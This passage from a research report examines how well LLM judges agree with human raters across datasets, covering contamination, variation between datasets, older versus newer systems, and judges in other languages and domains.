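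They also tried perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model isn't asked for a grade, so perplexity can't take account of what the raters were told to look for. Its correlation was still 0.41 on SummEval, higher than the judges' 0.38, but only 0.16 on InstruSum. A judge can apparently do fairly well on older summaries by recognising text that looks normal, but this is much less useful when a summary has to follow instructions. The tasks also differ, so the age of the systems isn't the only possible cause.

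*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests five judges built on Jev, a model that answers by picking from fixed options. On HelpSteer2, which contains newer chatbot answers, a baseline that always predicts the same rating did better than all five, probably because many of the dataset's ratings are alike.

Current models produce better simplifications than those ASSET covers. In *Redefining Simplicity* (2025), annotators compared GPT-4o's simplifications with ones written by people. For changes to sentence structure, they judged GPT-4o's better in overall quality in 84.7% of cases. *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (2024) warns that metrics may not be sensitive enough to distinguish between outputs as good as GPT-4's.

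#### When systems learn from judges

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 ways in which evaluation by language models can mislead. In the one called "Old Systems", researchers test a judge on systems from one era, which shows only whether it recognises the best systems of that era. Newer systems may also differ in kind, because developers now use LLM judges to build them.

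Dietz and colleagues took search systems from a 2024 competition and reordered each system's results using Umbrela, a tool that grades search results with a language model. The reordering improved the systems according to human ratings. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, its grades and the human ratings disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before reordering. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ratings.

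The systems behind ASSET, FeedbackQA and Summarize-from-Feedback were built before LLM judges were common, so none of them was trained to get high grades from one. A judge's high agreement with human ratings on these datasets can't show how well it will grade a chatbot trained on the grades of similar judges.

### JUDGE-BENCH: 20 datasets instead of four

JUDGE-BENCH, a collection by Bavaresco and colleagues, gives an idea of how much a judge's agreement with people varies between datasets. It has more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets, none of them among the four in this report. The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and earlier, using the raters' original instructions as prompts where they could. Some of the results are below, measured by Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman correlation for ratings on a scale.

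| Dataset | What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which answer follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same, with wrong answers built to fool a judge | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| QAGS | Whether a summary fits the article | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's replies are safe | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
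| ROSCOE-GSM8K | Reasoning about maths problems | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Recipe-generation | Recipes written by a model | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SummEval | News summaries | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Topical Chat | Replies in a conversation | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

LLMBar is the most informative comparison because its natural and adversarial parts have the same task and the same kind of label. Mixtral-8x22B looks like a good judge on the natural part but is not much better than chance on the adversarial part. A plausible wrong answer from a current model may be more like the adversarial examples.

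The negative results on safety partly reflect how the models answered. On DICES, they tended to call conversations unsafe or to answer that they were unsure. On a dataset of medical questions, where GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01, models often gave explanations instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one. Still, someone who wants a judge to assess safety would learn nothing about this problem from the four datasets.

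The best model also depended on which aspect of a reply was being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest to human ratings on verbosity and plausibility, while two Mixtral models were best on coherence and consistency. No model was good at judging how engaging a reply was.

Every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts on the datasets with rating scales. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may attend more to surface features, as models do, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so differences in task difficulty could also explain the gap. If the pattern is real, agreement with ASSET's and FeedbackQA's crowd workers would overstate how well a judge agrees with specialists. The models also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text. FeedbackQA's passages come from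 web pages, so this may also raise judges' agreement with its crowd workers.

#### What four datasets can show

GPT-4o's average Spearman correlation over the 15 datasets with rating scales was 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Testing it on only four of them could have given an average as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.74, depending on which four were chosen.

Researchers didn't choose ASSET, FeedbackQA, Summarize-from-Feedback and UltraFeedback at random, but even four randomly drawn datasets would give an average with a standard error of about $0.21/\sqrt{4} \approx 0.1$. A reported average of 0.50 would then be compatible with a true average between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. A prediction for one new task would be even less certain, since results for single datasets commonly lie 0.2 above or below the average.

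Prompt improvements don't reliably carry over either. Bavaresco and colleagues found no consistent gain from asking models to reason first, and none from adding worked examples or rewording the prompt on the three difficult datasets where they tried these changes. Murugadoss and colleagues found that adding detailed descriptions of the scale raised correlations by at most 4% overall. Roucher's gain on FeedbackQA from similar changes is therefore weak evidence that the same prompt would help elsewhere.

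### Ratings in the training data

All four datasets are free to download, so a judge may have been trained on them. Training on the ratings is much worse than training on the source texts, because the judge can then repeat the ratings instead of working them out. Training on the source texts alone is a minor problem. For example, nearly every large model has been trained on Wikipedia, but it still has to grade the simplifications in ASSET.

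Suppose a judge has memorised the labels for a share $m$ of the items and matches people on a share $a$ of the rest. Its measured accuracy is

$$a' = m + (1-m)\,a$$

A judge that would score 70% without memorisation scores 76% if it has memorised a fifth of the labels. It would also repeat the raters' careless mistakes, which a judge that hadn't memorised the labels couldn't predict. A score well above the noise ceiling would therefore suggest that the judge had memorised labels or shared the raters' biases.

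Two developers of specialised judges describe their training data in enough detail to check it for the four datasets. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained Google's FLAMe models on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks and list the sources in *Foundational Autoraters*. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a small judge trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. The paper doesn't name all 16 but states that they were published "after 2023".

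| Dataset | FLAMe | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | Not listed | Ruled out by date |
| FeedbackQA | Listed | Ruled out by date |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Listed, both preferences and ratings | Ruled out by date |
| UltraFeedback | Not listed; Google excluded labels by models such as GPT-4 | Unclear |

FLAMe was trained on ratings from FeedbackQA and Summarize-from-Feedback, so its results on either would show how well it had learned those ratings, not how well it judges unfamiliar text. Even unused items from the same datasets would be easier for it, because it has learned the raters' habits. Vu and colleagues avoid this problem in their own tests by keeping 11 of the 12 benchmarks out of training.

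Switching to a similar dataset may not help, because FLAMe's list also includes SummEval and the simplification ratings from *LENS*. The *LENS* ratings cover four of the programs in ASSET.

UltraFeedback's status for Selene Mini is unclear because the dataset came out in 2023 but its paper came out in 2024. It may still have influenced the model indirectly, because Selene Mini's developers used ArmoRM, a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback, to decide which examples to keep from four of their largest datasets. A list of training datasets would not show this influence.

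Outsiders can't check whether most general-purpose models were trained on the test data. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) can't rule out contamination because Jev's training data are secret, so it looks for indirect signs. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) lists possible exposure to the test data and the age of the search systems among its limitations. JUDGE-BENCH's overview marks three of its 20 datasets as leaked and two as not leaked, and gives no information on the other 15.

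Leaked data don't guarantee a high score. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.34 on CoLA, one of the three leaked datasets, which consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Four of the five other models in the main table did better on it. Contamination is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, though it may not be the cause.

### Other languages, experts and tasks

The human-rated datasets among the four contain only English text, mostly a few sentences long, and none of the raters were subject specialists. Several newer studies have people rate other kinds of text, but each covers a narrow area.

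*GreekBarBench* (2025) extends the testing of LLM judges to legal reasoning in Greek. The LLM judges grade free-text answers that cite the law. The benchmark measures their agreement with legal experts using soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit for nearly correct rankings. It covers one language and one legal system, so it can't show whether a judge does equally well elsewhere.

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tests LLM judges on computer code. On code generation, large models such as GPT-4o matched people's scores about as well as conventional metrics did. On summaries of code, their correlations with people's scores barely reached 0.30 and were sometimes negative, while conventional metrics did better but stayed below 0.50. Success on Reddit summaries therefore seems to be weak evidence that a judge will do well on summaries of code.

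In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three people and five models rated answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on the quality of the answers, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective aspects. Three raters are few for questions on which cultures differ, but rating the same answers on several aspects makes the aspects easier to compare than usual.

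Agreement between people and LLM judges varies just as much by aspect in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), where both rated how 25 models behave. Their average ratings of 300 samples correlated at 0.60 for how guarded a model was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. The samples covered a wide range of scores by design, so the correlations would probably be lower on ordinary samples.

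People sometimes agree closely about recent text. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967, far higher than in any of the four datasets. Either the responses differed greatly in quality or the raters followed very similar standards. With so little noise in the ratings, nearly all of a judge's disagreement with the average rating would be the judge's own error.

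None of these studies covers AI agents, which use tools and complete tasks in many steps. *Atla Selene Mini* says future judges will have to assess tool use and multi-step work. A rater may need to check an agent's files, commands and intermediate decisions as well as its final message, so ratings of a few sentences are a poor guide to how well an LLM would judge this work.

### Why the old datasets are still useful

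The four datasets are free and don't change, so researchers can compare a new judge method with earlier ones on the same targets. Newer studies often use different tests. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026), for example, tests a panel of seven judges on RewardBench, LLMBar, SummEval and Arena100K, so its results can't be compared with CARE's on any of this report's four datasets.

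Fresh human ratings are also scarce. Zhu and colleagues point out that anyone setting up a panel must divide the rated items between choosing the judges, fitting the method that combines their grades and checking the result. In 16 of their 20 comparisons, simple methods of combining the judges' grades had a lower error than a flexible table of every combination of grades, because there were too few ratings to fill the table. Old datasets can at least help narrow the choice of judges before a researcher pays for new ratings.

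Results on these datasets identify bad judges more reliably than good ones. Suppose half of all judges are good enough for current text, and 95% of those judges and 60% of the rest pass a test on old text. A judge that passes has a 61% chance of being good enough, only slightly above the original 50%, while a judge that fails has an 11% chance. These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance will appear whenever a test is easy. In *Judge's Verdict*, for instance, 27 of the 54 judges qualified as human-like, so the test can rule out the other half but doesn't show which of those 27 to use.

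Researchers can also make the old datasets harder by keeping only close comparisons, such as the Summarize-from-Feedback pairs in which the model trained on human feedback wrote both summaries.

Selecting items on which raters disagree is riskier, because it can make a judge look better than people. He et al. found this effect even when the "judge" was another person. One of their remedies is to treat the judge as one more rater and measure agreement between each pair of raters.
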